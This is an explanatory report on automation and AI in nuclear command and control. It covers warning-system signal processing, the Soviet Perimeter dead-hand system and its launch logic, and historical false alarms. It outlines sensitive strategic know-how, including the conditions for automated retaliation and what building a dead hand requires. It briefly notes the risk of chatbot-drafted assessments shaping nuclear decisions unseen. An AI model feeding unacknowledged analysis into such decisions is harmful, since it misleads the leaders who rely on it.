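# Rule-based automation and frontier AI in debates about nuclear risk

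## How a nuclear launch is decided and where machines take part

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of people, sensors, links and procedures through which a state decides on and orders the use of nuclear weapons. Machines have been part of it since the 1950s, when the United States connected its air-defence centres through one of the first computer networks, as Cortino and Murphy (2026) recount in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*. Public debate now largely refers to these machines as "artificial intelligence", a term that writing about nuclear war applies to systems with little in common. These include Perimeter, a Soviet system of the 1980s for ensuring retaliation after the leadership had died, which relied on sensors, radio links and preset conditions; the software in missile-warning radars, which calculates the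 paths of objects from their echoes; and ChatGPT, which produces text.

Well-informed people can seem to contradict each other because they mean different things by "AI". In September 2025, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, wrote that automation and AI had been integral to nuclear weapons systems for decades. In the same month, Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Mishra and Reiner were including missile-warning software that follows fixed rules, which they call "rule-based AI". Shanahan, a US lieutenant general, was thinking mostly of newer models that learn from data. Both statements can be true, but headlines based on them could contradict each other.

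The older machinery keeps reappearing under the newer name. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and Machine Learning as Risk Factors*, cite a magazine account of the Soviet "doomsday machine" in a chapter about machine learning, and Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, treat automated nuclear threats as a matter of artificial intelligence. Chatbots have added a fresh worry. Their spread has sharpened fears about AI in decisions where a mistake could be catastrophic, as Messmer (2025) notes in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*

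### Automation, machine learning and frontier language models

Automation means that a machine carries out a step instead of a person. The simplest form is a rule-based system, which follows rules its designers wrote in advance and does not learn from data. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating below a set temperature. Engineers can test such a system thoroughly because the same input always gives the same output, but it will still follow its rules in a situation nobody foresaw.

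Machine learning replaces the written conditions with examples. Engineers give a program thousands of labelled cases, such as satellite images with and without a missile launcher, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its output matches the labels. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and in a large model nobody can fully work it out from those numbers afterwards.

A frontier language model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, trained on very large amounts of text and other data. Like narrower machine-learning systems, it learns from data, but the same model can summarise an intelligence report, write software and argue about strategy. Its output is fluent even when it is wrong.

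Military planners have had reasons to prefer rule-based systems. Mishra and Reiner observe that those responsible for nuclear systems have historically favoured technology whose reasoning they could inspect, predict and verify. The European Leadership Network's *AI and nuclear command control and communications* (2024) similarly argues that models based on deep learning, the many-layered form of machine learning behind today's best systems, bring more and different problems into NC3 than the rule-based models already there.

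### From sensor to launch

The United States publishes far more about its NC3 than other nuclear states do, so any step-by-step account relies heavily on the American system. That system is unusually large. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives an estimate of 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. Officials divide the work of these systems in several ways. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, as quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Modernizing Space-Based Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2024), lists five functions, including attack warning, planning and the execution of presidential orders. A simpler sequence is more useful for judging claims about AI: sensing, assessment, decision, transmission of the order, and firing.

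Infrared satellites are the first to detect a rising missile, spotting its intense heat within minutes of liftoff. Ground radars pick up the missile later and follow it through the middle of its flight. Conventional signal processing turns the raw signals into a track, using fixed mathematical procedures to pick out objects from noise and follow them. Machines have to do this because no person could read the raw data fast enough.

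Assessment is the step of deciding whether a detected track means the country is under attack. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, describe how it works in the United States. Software compares the processed data with preset thresholds, such as a strong heat signature or a ballistic path, and automatically generates an alert if the data exceed them. An alert requires detection by at least two independent sensor systems. The Congressional Research Service explains that this check, officially called "dual phenomenology", requires the two sources to rest on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, so that whatever causes a false detection in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. Other software calculates where and when each missile will land, and compares the tracks with intelligence databases to help judge whether the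 alarm is real. Officers in command centres then review the result. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, roughly accurately describes the existing early-warning systems as "semi-automated".

A machine-learning model might combine more sources than fixed software can, or separate warheads from decoys more reliably. Saltini and colleagues expect the United States to use machine learning for both. They infer this from official statements and public sources, because much of the system is classified.

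In the United States, only the president can decide to launch nuclear weapons. Decision-assistance software sets out options and their likely consequences for leaders who have little time to read them, so it can influence the decision without having any authority to launch. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current AI could help to cause a nuclear war by flooding leaders with information, speeding up escalation and amplifying their mental blind spots. Shanahan describes a less visible possibility, in which an analyst far outside the nuclear system uses a chatbot to draft an assessment that is passed up to the people weighing a nuclear option, who never learn that a language model shaped it. That risk is real, but it is separate from the risk of a machine with launch authority, and evidence for one is not evidence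 for the other.

Once a person has decided to launch, machines again handle most of the steps. Pre-programmed systems compose an authenticated order, called an emergency action message, and several channels carry it at once. Very-low-frequency transmitters reach submerged submarines, and aircraft can relay the order if an attack has destroyed the ground stations. The United States formerly had another backup, the Emergency Rocket Communications System, introduced in the 1960s. It could broadcast launch codes from a transmitter on a missile if leaders had no other way to get an order out, but it did not decide whether to send the order.

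In the last step, crews receive the order, check that it is authentic and launch. In a policy statement in its defence act for fiscal year 2025, the US Congress said that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution" of a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

Firing is the easiest step in this chain to automate, since a relay or a few lines of code can close a circuit, and engineers could have built that decades ago. Assessment is much harder, because a machine that acts on its own assessment must be right about whether an attack is happening. A state can therefore build a dangerous system without sophisticated AI, by using very simple equipment to replace the human at the final step and accepting crude judgement about when to fire.

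Kristensen and Korda (2026) write in *World nuclear forces* that AI and machine learning clearly already contribute to the development and operation of many NC3 systems. They report that analysts assume the main uses are in support work, such as predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and routine monitoring of forces, and not in launch authority, targeting or crisis decision support. This remains an assumption because all nine nuclear states keep these systems secret.

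### Launching early, launching late, and losing the leaders

How much a state gains from automating any of this depends on when it plans to fire. Under launch on warning, a state fires when its sensors indicate an attack but before any warhead has landed, so that its missiles leave before the incoming ones can destroy them. An intercontinental missile takes less than thirty minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Detection, confirmation, consultation and transmission must all happen in that time, which leaves a leader a few minutes to think. The state must also act on sensor readings alone, and if they are wrong, it starts a war by responding to an attack that never happened.

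The alternative is to retaliate after impact. A leader who waits knows that an attack has happened and may have hours or days to consider the reply. But waiting only works if enough weapons survive, somebody with authority survives to order their use, and the order can still reach those weapons. Large nuclear powers rely on submarines, airborne command posts and backup communication links to meet these conditions.

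States with small arsenals have much less assurance that some of their warheads would survive an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying any given warhead before its owner can use it, and that each attempt is independent. About 220 warheads would survive from an arsenal of 4,400, roughly Russia's usable stockpile, but only about 3 from an arsenal of 60, roughly North Korea's. The chance that none of the 60 survived would be 0.95 to the power of 60, or nearly 5 per cent. In practice the chance of losing everything is higher, because warheads share storage sites and launchers share roads, so one piece of good intelligence can let an attacker destroy several weapons at once.

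Even on these generous assumptions, however, an attacker would face about a 95 per cent chance that at least one warhead survives, which is a terrible risk if any of its cities are in range. A small arsenal can therefore still deter, but only as long as the attacker believes that someone will be able to order the launch of the surviving weapons.

This is why such states worry so much about a decapitation strike, which aims to kill or isolate the leaders who can order nuclear use. If it succeeds, the surviving weapons may go unused. On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, along with other senior officials, and hit command facilities of the Revolutionary Guard, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The strikes show that capable militaries can kill a head of state at the opening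 of a campaign and sometimes choose to. Because Iran had no known nuclear weapon, they do not show whether anyone would attempt the same against a nuclear-armed state.

One old remedy is pre-delegation, in which the leader gives subordinates authority in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, for instance if the capital has been destroyed and nobody answers. It requires trust but no new technology. It is also in tension with what Cortino and Murphy call the "always/never" requirement, that weapons must always fire when the legitimate authority orders it and never otherwise. Each officer who receives advance authority makes it more certain that a legitimate order will be carried out, but also makes a launch without one more likely, because that officer might misread a communications failure as a decapitation strike, or disobey. The risk of disobedience gives a leader who fears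 his own generals an extra reason to hesitate.

Another option is a dead hand, an arrangement to ensure retaliation after the leadership has been killed or cut off. It may or may not keep a human in the final step. Automation appeals to a ruler who fears a coup, because a machine will not stage one. The weakness of a dead hand is that somebody must specify, years ahead, exactly what counts as proof that the leadership is gone. Leaders can also choose to launch at the first sign of attack. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* treats reducing this "use it or lose it" pressure as one purpose of reliable command and control, and leaders without such command and control face more of it.

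### Which states are in question

A "weaker nuclear state" here means one that has a small arsenal and few warning sensors and fears losing its weapons or its leaders to a first strike. North Korea and Pakistan are the main examples. Kristensen and Korda estimate that in January 2026 North Korea had assembled around 60 warheads and held enough material for at least 90, while Pakistan had around 170 warheads.

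India and Israel serve as comparisons rather than members of the group because their situations differ in ways other than arsenal size. India has about 190 warheads, hardly more than Pakistan, and Israel has about 90, which is closer to North Korea's total than to anyone else's. India is further along than Pakistan in building a force of aircraft, land-based missiles and submarines, and may have begun to put a few warheads to sea, while Pakistan's sea-based weapons are still in testing. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions. India used conventional weapons, and both governments took care to keep the fighting below the nuclear level, but the strikes showed Pakistani planners that those bases are exposed. Saltini and colleagues also point out that India and Pakistan both keep their command hubs close to their political centres,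 which raises the concern that one strike could disable the whole command arrangement.

Russia inherited Perimeter, the historical model for most discussion of automated retaliation, but it is not a weak state. Russia and the United States own nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads that Kristensen and Korda estimate are on high alert. A system that made sense for the Soviet Union in the 1980s, with thousands of warheads and its own network of sensors, may be neither affordable nor useful for North Korea.

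Iran remains outside the group because it has no known warhead, and so no launch decision to hand to a machine, but its status is less certain than it was. The International Atomic Energy Agency puts Iran's stockpile at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, the Associated Press reported in November 2026. That is a short technical step from weapons grade and enough for perhaps ten bombs. Inspectors have had no access to the sites bombed in June 2025 and cannot confirm the current state of the material. US intelligence agencies reportedly believe that the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, is more interested in a weapon than his father was, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons*.

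Anyone judging a claim that a state has put AI in charge of its nuclear weapons therefore has to ask which function in the launch chain the machine would perform, which technology it would use, whether that state could build it, and what frontier AI would add to existing systems.

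## Hard-wired retaliation: the Soviet Perimeter system

The best-documented dead hand is the Soviet Perimeter system, built with 1970s electronics. Development began in 1974, flight tests followed from 1979, and the system entered service in January 1985. In *Is the Dead Hand back?*, Pavel Podvig (2026), a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, uses "Perimeter" for only one part of the system, a set of rockets that carry radio transmitters, and "Dead Hand" for the general Soviet approach to command. Most other writers use "Perimeter" for the whole arrangement, from the switch in Moscow to the rockets. That wider sense is the relevant one for judging how much of a launch decision a machine could take over.

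### Why Soviet planners wanted it

In the second half of the 1960s, a government commission studied how the Soviet Union should respond to a nuclear attack. According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, the planners rejected launch on warning in favour of riding out the attack and retaliating afterwards. One reason was that the country had no radars stationed far forward, so its leaders would have had too little time between the warning and the first explosions. Another was that American missiles in the 1970s were too inaccurate to destroy most Soviet silos. But the leaders in the Kremlin, who would have had to order the retaliation, would have been among the first targets.

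Perimeter dealt with that problem. Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet rocket forces who worked on the system, believed that it also made a mistaken war less likely. Thompson (2009) explains the reasoning in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, the *Wired* article that made Perimeter widely known. Leaders who saw an ambiguous radar signal could turn the system on and wait instead of firing at once. They could turn it off again if the signal came from a flock of geese, and if it came from missiles, retaliation would follow even if the leaders were dead. An explosion on one's own soil is also much easier to confirm than a launch on the other side of the world. This is a good argument, but it only works for leaders who trust the system, and it is unknown how much Soviet leaders trusted it.

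### From the switch to the rockets

In peacetime, Soviet launch equipment was physically unable to carry out a launch order. The leadership first had to issue a "preliminary command", during a crisis or after the warning system had reported an attack. This command opened the channels that could carry a launch order. It also authorised at least one reserve command post to give the order itself if certain conditions were met. Podvig notes that the threshold for issuing the preliminary command was not prohibitively high, because it launched nothing. In an interview summarised in *Dead Hand Revealed* (2010), Vitalii Kataev, a former adviser on the Communist Party's Central Committee staff, described what seems to be the same step as lifting a block on firing.

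Once active, the system monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether any link to the General Staff, the top military headquarters, still worked. According to Thompson, if a link worked and perhaps fifteen minutes to an hour passed without further signs of an attack, the system would shut down, because its designers assumed that officials were still alive to give orders themselves.

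If the links failed, authority passed to duty officers in a protected bunker. In his 2009 book *The Dead Hand*, the journalist David Hoffman writes that three or four of them were stationed in a concrete globe deep underground outside Moscow. According to a summary of his account in Daily Kos (2009), the officers had to establish that the switch was on, that all communication with the Kremlin and the commanders had stopped, and that there was seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes. If all three conditions were met, they could launch the command rockets.

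A command rocket carries a transmitter instead of a warhead. It flies over the missile fields and repeats the launch order and authorisation codes for 20 to 50 minutes, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited. Missiles in silos could launch on this signal without any action by their crews.

The Soviet Union rehearsed the sequence on 13 November 1984. American intelligence tracked two missiles, fired 40 minutes apart, in what looked like an ordinary test. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) reconstructed the exercise from interviews with Russians who designed and operated the system and with American officials. The General Staff sent a "fail deadly" message, containing part of the unlock codes, to a radio station near Moscow, which then sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site.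 In flight, the rocket relayed the order to a heavy missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka. The test is good evidence that the final steps worked without local crews, but much weaker evidence about the decision to launch. This is because the General Staff started the exercise itself, and Blair writes that a small team had to be at the station to carry out certain mechanical procedures.

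### The rule behind it

The whole arrangement reduces to a conjunction, a statement that is true only if every part of it is true:

launch order = A AND D AND L AND C

Perimeter launches a retaliatory strike only if the leadership has activated the system, sensors register nuclear detonations on Soviet territory, the links to the leadership are lost, and the crew acts. A fully automatic version would require only the first three conditions.

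| Situation | A | D | L | Without a crew | With a crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime earthquake cuts communications and fools the sensors | no | yes | yes | no launch | no launch |
| Earthquake in a crisis cuts communications but does not fool the sensors | yes | no | yes | no launch | no launch |
| Earthquake in a crisis cuts communications and fools the sensors | yes | yes | yes | launch | launch only if the crew acts |
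| Nuclear attack, leaders alive and in contact | yes | yes | no | leaders decide | leaders decide |
| Nuclear attack kills the leaders after activation | yes | yes | yes | launch | launch only if the crew acts |
| Nuclear attack kills the leaders before activation | no | yes | yes | no launch | no launch |
| Conventional strike kills the leaders in a crisis | yes | no | yes | no launch | no launch |

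An earthquake shakes the ground but produces no flash, burst of radiation or blast wave. It would therefore satisfy D if any one of these signals is enough, but not if D requires all of them. *Dead Hand Revealed* lists the triggers with an "or" between them, but its summary is loosely worded and so is weak evidence of how the circuit worked. Requiring all the signals could also make the system miss a real attack, because the attack may destroy some of the sensors before they can transmit.

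The earthquake also shows why a long list of launch conditions can make a system seem safer than it is. Suppose that during one tense week the chance of a false detonation reading is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of losing all links by accident is 1 in 100. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 100,000. But if there is also a 1 in 2,000 chance of an earthquake that cuts the cables and causes a false reading, the joint risk is at least 1 in 2,000, which is fifty times higher. These numbers are invented, but the problem of a shared cause is real, and a system without a crew has no further check to prevent a launch.

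The Soviet rule has the opposite weakness against a conventional decapitation strike, which would not trigger retaliation because it never satisfies D. This mattered little in the 1980s, when Moscow expected a decapitation strike to be nuclear, but it matters more now that conventional strikes have killed Iran's supreme leader. A state could close the gap by dropping D, so that loss of contact during a crisis was enough to trigger retaliation. But under that rule, A AND L, a cut cable or a power failure could start a nuclear war. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law provides for automatic retaliation for an attack on its command system, and its wording does not require a nuclear explosion.

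### Was the last step ever automatic?

People who worked in or near the Soviet system have given conflicting accounts of whether it included an automatic trigger. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) contains interviews that a Pentagon contractor conducted around the end of the Cold War. General Andrian Danilevich, who had advised the chief of the General Staff on doctrine, said that the Soviets had explored automatic triggers but stopped developing them because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Several others said that an automatic trigger had entered service, to be activated only in a crisis. Viktor Surikov, from a missile research institute, recalled that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev had rejected the automatic design on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin, but Korobushin himself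 said that Russia had such a system.

This disagreement may arise partly because people are describing different steps in the chain. The command rockets and the silo missiles could work without local crews, so an officer thinking of that stage could truthfully call the system automatic. Blair's article shows how easily the steps can be confused. It describes thousands of warheads launching "automatically" and, a few paragraphs later, a team that the system requires.

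A document from 1985 provides stronger evidence than anyone's recollections. In it, Oleg Belyakov, a Central Committee official responsible for military industry, complained that colleagues had neglected a proposal for a fully automated retaliation system. Leaders would have activated it in a crisis and notified the adversary. Belyakov is unlikely to have asked for a system the rocket forces were already operating. Podvig concludes from such documents that the leadership gave the idea too little support and that the Soviet system never ran in a fully automated mode. He adds that it is unknown how much freedom the bunker crew had.

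*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes an early plan in which leaders would have activated the system at the first signs of an attack, and the command rockets would have launched unless a stop order arrived within a set time. According to the paper, decision-makers rejected the plan because they might have been unable to stop the countdown. If a communications link had failed during a false alarm, the stop order would not have arrived and the launch would have started a war.

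More recently, Victor Khalin, a retired major general who helped upgrade one of the reserve command posts after 2005, has written that the post can now work in both an "automated" mode, in which an operator still acts, and an "automatic" mode, in which the signal goes straight to the launch circuitry. Podvig accepts the claim but says the capability also existed in the 1980s. Most likely, the Soviet Union could have run the last step without a person and chose not to. Which mode Russia would choose in a war is not public.

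Podvig also doubts that the choice between a crew and automation matters much at this point in the chain. If an officer inside a mountain will turn the key whenever a red light comes on, a wire from the light to the key would do the same job. He worries more about the earlier steps, where people assess the warning data and issue the preliminary command. But he also cites an incident from Yarynich's book that suggests crews are worth having. The rocket forces' command centre once sent a preliminary command by mistake, and only one missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness. The others recognised the error. Officers who know something about the situation and feel free to doubt an order are a safeguard, but a crew in a sealed bunker with dead telephone lines has much less information with which to judge an order.

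### What Russian officers have said since

Accounts of Perimeter's later history also conflict. Mikhail Timoshenko, a retired colonel, wrote in the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that the system had made its decisions independently and that Russia took it off duty in June 1995. *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, which translates his account, also includes the opposing view of Viktor Yesin, a general and former head of the rocket forces' main staff, who said in 2018 that Perimeter was "functioning" and had even been improved. Sergei Karakayev, the serving commander of the rocket forces, had already confirmed in 2011 that it was operational. Yesin and Karakayev held far more senior posts than Timoshenko, and their version fits the physical evidence better. In 2009, the journalist who wrote the *Wired* article said in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* that the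 system was still in place but on lower alert.

In September 2026 three news organisations reported a large building project at one of the reserve command posts, a bunker called Object 1335 inside Mount Kosvinsky Kamen in the Urals. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) draws on Russian procurement records from 2018 to 2024, which include orders for enough steel to build three Eiffel Towers and more than 600 kilometres of electric cable. Podvig disputes the word "reactivated". A chronology of the bunker on a photographed poster shows that construction began in 1982 and that the site has long operated without being shut down. He also sees no sign that the upgrade changed the bunker's function.

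Experts also disagree about the motive. *Russia has modernised the "Perimeter" nuclear retaliation system* (Esina, 2026), a Russian newspaper report, quotes the American arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks Moscow is worried about growing American capabilities. The Norwegian intelligence lecturer Tom Røseth links the work to American use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran, but this cannot explain why the work began, since the orders started in 2018 and the United States bombed Iran's underground sites in 2025. Podvig regards a command post that can survive an attack as a normal part of any nuclear force. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that President Putin had in any case called publicly for continuous upgrades to nuclear command and control, "no matter how modern and advanced" the systems already were.

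### Dead hands without computers

Britain's equivalent of the Soviet "Dead Hand" is a set of handwritten letters. Each new prime minister writes identical letters to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines, and each submarine carries its letter in a safe. A commander opens it only if Britain appears to have been destroyed and nobody with authority can be reached. The prime minister may instruct the commander to retaliate, hold fire, use his own judgement or place the submarine under an ally's command. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that before opening the safe, a crew checks, among other things, whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

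These letters of last resort use nearly the same conditions as Perimeter: prior instructions from the leader, signs of national destruction, lost contact and a crew that acts. However, a submarine hidden at sea can wait for days while its officers confirm what has happened, whereas a bunker that may itself be under attack cannot. Because the letter may forbid retaliation, it also preserves a leader's choice after death, unlike a launch circuit.

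The United States relied on pre-delegation. According to Blair, from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear detonations on American soil. These conditions correspond to L and D in the Soviet rule, but officers assessed them instead of sensors and relays. The United States also had the hardware for a system closer to Perimeter, including the Emergency Rocket Communications System and a worldwide network for detecting nuclear explosions. Thompson writes that it never joined them into one system because it feared accidents. Two American analysts nevertheless proposed an AI-based dead hand in 2019.

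### What it takes to build one

A state that wanted its own version of Perimeter would need five things:

- Sensors that can distinguish a nuclear explosion from an earthquake or a large conventional bomb, in enough places that one strike cannot destroy them all.
- Links that still work after an attack. The Soviet Union used command rockets, buried low-frequency antennas and airborne command posts, and it chose Kosvinsky Kamen partly because radio waves pass through the rock.
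- Protected launchers. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.
- A crew that the leader trusts to act after his death and not before, with codes that become usable only after activation. A fully automatic version needs no crew for the launch itself, but people must still maintain and guard it.
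- Very little computing. A few relays and a timer can evaluate A AND D AND L.

The cost of a system like Perimeter lies in its hardened bunkers and the rockets that transmit the launch order, so better software would not reduce it much. A state with a small arsenal could easily build the circuitry for the launch rule, but without this infrastructure it would not have a working dead hand, because the order could not reach a surviving missile.

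### How it fails

A dead hand can fail by firing when it should not. Podvig reports that Soviet designers required the chance of an unauthorised launch to be comparable to that of a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Such a target is almost impossible to verify, since nobody can test a system against every combination of accidents that a real crisis might produce. The mistaken preliminary command shows that human error can also satisfy the first condition.

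The system can also fail to fire. A surprise attack may come before anyone activates it, or may destroy most of the missiles it would launch. Yesin conceded that by the time Perimeter was working, Russia would have few missiles left. Aging equipment is another risk. In the late 1990s Russia's central command system sometimes dropped into a neutral state in which it could not send orders, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, and many of its components were years overdue for replacement.

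Secrecy causes a third kind of failure, because a dead hand can deter only an enemy who knows it exists. Belyakov's proposal included a warning to the adversary for this reason, but the Soviet Union never tried to explain its approach to Washington. ABC News reported that when Thompson described Perimeter to James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that."

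### How an outsider could recognise one

Tests offer the most distinctive evidence. When a rocket broadcasts during its flight and a second missile launches far away within the hour, the sequence is hard to explain as anything but a rehearsal of remote launch. Observers can record both flights and still miss the connection, as happened with the 1984 exercise. Dedicated units are another sign. Russia keeps one missile division, at Yurya, whose rockets carry transmitters instead of warheads.

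Construction is easier to see but is weaker evidence, because a deep bunker with buried antennas may house an ordinary reserve headquarters, and seismic and radiation sensors also monitor nuclear tests. Stronger evidence would be equipment that connects those sensors to a launch centre, or drills in which crews practise acting after losing contact with the leadership. Laws and public threats show what a government wants others to believe, which may differ from what its engineers have built.

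None of these signs would show whether a person or an automatic mechanism completes the final step. Even after four decades, the evidence on that question comes from a few documents and from officers who contradict one another.

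## Conventional signal processing in missile warning

A report from the missile-warning system was one of the events that could lead Soviet leaders to activate Perimeter. Conventional signal processing produces such reports by turning a faint radio echo or a bright spot in an infrared image into a message that missiles will land in a certain area at a certain time. Like Mishra and Reiner, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024) classes this processing as "rule-based AI". By that definition, AI has already given several false warnings of nuclear attack, though the systems involved used only rules written by engineers, not machine learning.

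### From an echo to a detection

A warning radar sends out radio pulses and receives their echoes. The delay of an echo gives the distance to the object, and the direction of the beam gives its bearing and elevation. The processor divides the sky into cells, each covering a short stretch of distance in one direction, and measures the power received from each cell. It measures some power even for an empty cell, because the receiver's electronics produce random noise. The processor therefore applies a threshold and reports a detection only where the power exceeds it.

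In the standard model of receiver noise, the chance that noise in one cell exceeds T times its average power is e^-T. A threshold of 13.8 times the average gives a false-alarm chance of one in a million. If the radar examines a million cells in each scan, noise alone will cause about one false detection per scan. Raising the threshold to 20.7 times the average would cut this to about one every thousand scans, but the radar would miss fainter echoes. Because the strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance, the radar would detect a given warhead at only about 90 per cent of the previous range.

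Repetition is a cheaper way to remove noise. Suppose the processor reports an object only if the same cell exceeds the threshold in at least three of five consecutive scans. There are ten ways to choose three scans out of five, so the chance of a false report from one cell is about

10 × (10^-6)^3 = 10^-17

Across a million cells, the probability that noise causes a false report is about 10^-11, or one in 100 billion, for each five-scan window. If a window lasts ten seconds, that would mean about one false report in 30,000 years. A real object that exceeds the threshold in 90 per cent of scans would pass the test 99 per cent of the time.

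A missile travels several kilometres a second, so it will not stay in one cell. The processor has to accept later detections in any cell the object could have reached. With 100 such cells each time, the chance of a false report rises to about 10^-7 per window, or one false report every three years. Further checks on speed and direction reduce that chance.

All these figures depend on the assumption that noise is independent from one scan to the next. They don't account for real objects other than missiles, or for faults that put the same signal in the same place on every scan. Either can pass the three-out-of-five test as easily as a missile.

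Infrared satellites face a similar trade-off. US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the American warning system after two false alerts in June 1980. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), they explain that the satellites compared each heat source with the recorded signatures of Soviet missiles, but that other things on the ground and in the atmosphere gave similar readings. A system sensitive enough to catch every launch also picked up many of these. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, American command posts held 3,703 routine conferences, nearly seven a day, about harmless readings or adjustments to the sensors. They held another 147 to evaluate possible threats. Fixed rules did the first sorting in this system, but Agahi reports that developers are now training classifiers for the same task.

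### From detections to a predicted impact point

The processor next joins the detections into a track. It predicts where the object should be at the next scan, then moves its estimate part of the way from the prediction towards the new measurement. Suppose an object is 2,060 km away and approaching at 6 km per second. Ten seconds later it should be at 2,000 km. If the radar measures 2,004 km and the processor gives equal weight to prediction and measurement, the new estimate is 2,002 km. The processor also lowers its estimate of the speed slightly, because the object has travelled less than expected. The Kalman filter, a standard version of this method, recalculates the weights at every step from the likely errors in the prediction and the measurement.

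Once a missile's engines have stopped and it has left the atmosphere, gravity alone determines its path. Its position and velocity at one moment are then enough to calculate where it will land, although an error of one metre per second in the speed shifts the predicted landing point by kilometres.

The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), which the United States built in Greenland, Alaska and England from 1958, used a simple form of this calculation. Its largest antennas swept two fan-shaped beams across the sky, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7 degrees. When a missile rose through both beams, the computer could estimate its path from the two positions and the time between them. Planners expected to forecast the impact point to within 300 miles, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force study. A separate tracking radar would then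 follow the object, improve the forecast and rule out false alarms.

The last step is dual phenomenology, which means checking a warning against a second kind of sensor. If each kind gave a false report in one hour out of 10,000, and the errors were independent, both would do so in the same hour about once in 11,000 years. This check protects against sensor errors but not against errors in the computers and links that carry the sensors' reports, because a single fault there can imitate an attack that every sensor has confirmed.

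### The moon over Thule, 1960

The BMEWS station at Thule in Greenland began operating on 1 October 1960, with four search radars and no tracking radar. On 5 October, after its radars detected the rising moon, it sent a level-five alarm, the highest level, to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command responsible for warning of an attack on North America. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright 2015) gives the reported certainty of an attack as 99.9 per cent.

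These echoes came from a real object, so the tests for noise could not have rejected them. The computer misjudged the object's distance. An echo takes about 2.6 seconds to return from the moon, but only 0.03 seconds from a missile at the edge of the radar's range. A radar that sends each pulse as soon as missile echoes from the last one have had time to return will have sent more than eighty pulses before the moon echo arrives. If it measures the delay from the latest pulse, the moon appears to be a few thousand kilometres away. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* confirms that the echoes looked the same on the screens as those from much nearer missiles.

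Accounts of the human reaction differ. *Time* describes a "frantic flap", with bombers waiting on runways. In the memoir *BMEWS*, McManus (1996), a former Thule technician, recalls that NORAD locked the doors of its headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain for several hours. That detail must be wrong, because the Cheyenne Mountain complex did not open until 1966. Ray's version is calmer and probably closer to the records, although the writer of an official history has reasons to present the staff as composed. According to Ray, NORAD officers treated the alarm as false because the computer had predicted no impacts. The moon also took 20 minutes to climb from the lower beam to the upper one, while a missile would have done so within a couple of minutes.

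Engineers soon added a device called the "Moon Gater". It changed the receiver's frequency every second and a half when the moon was due to rise, so that the moon's echoes, which took 2.6 seconds to return, arrived on the wrong frequency. Electrical interference from vehicles near the antennas then caused other false alarms, as did orbiting satellites and their fragments until a further modification in July 1961. Engineers wrote each new rule after the existing ones had failed.

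### Simulated missiles and a faulty chip, 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD, the Pentagon and its alternate command centre showed a massive Soviet attack. The computers were correctly processing simulated data. Press reports blamed a staff member for loading a training tape by mistake. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) corrects this account, explaining that NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and that the simulated data somehow reached the live displays. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure.

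Minuteman launch crews received a preliminary warning, at least ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes how officers then checked the raw data from the satellites and radars. Neither showed any missiles, and the officers cancelled the alert within minutes. This check mattered more than usual because the simulation was designed to look like a plausible attack, and nothing on the display showed that it was a simulation.

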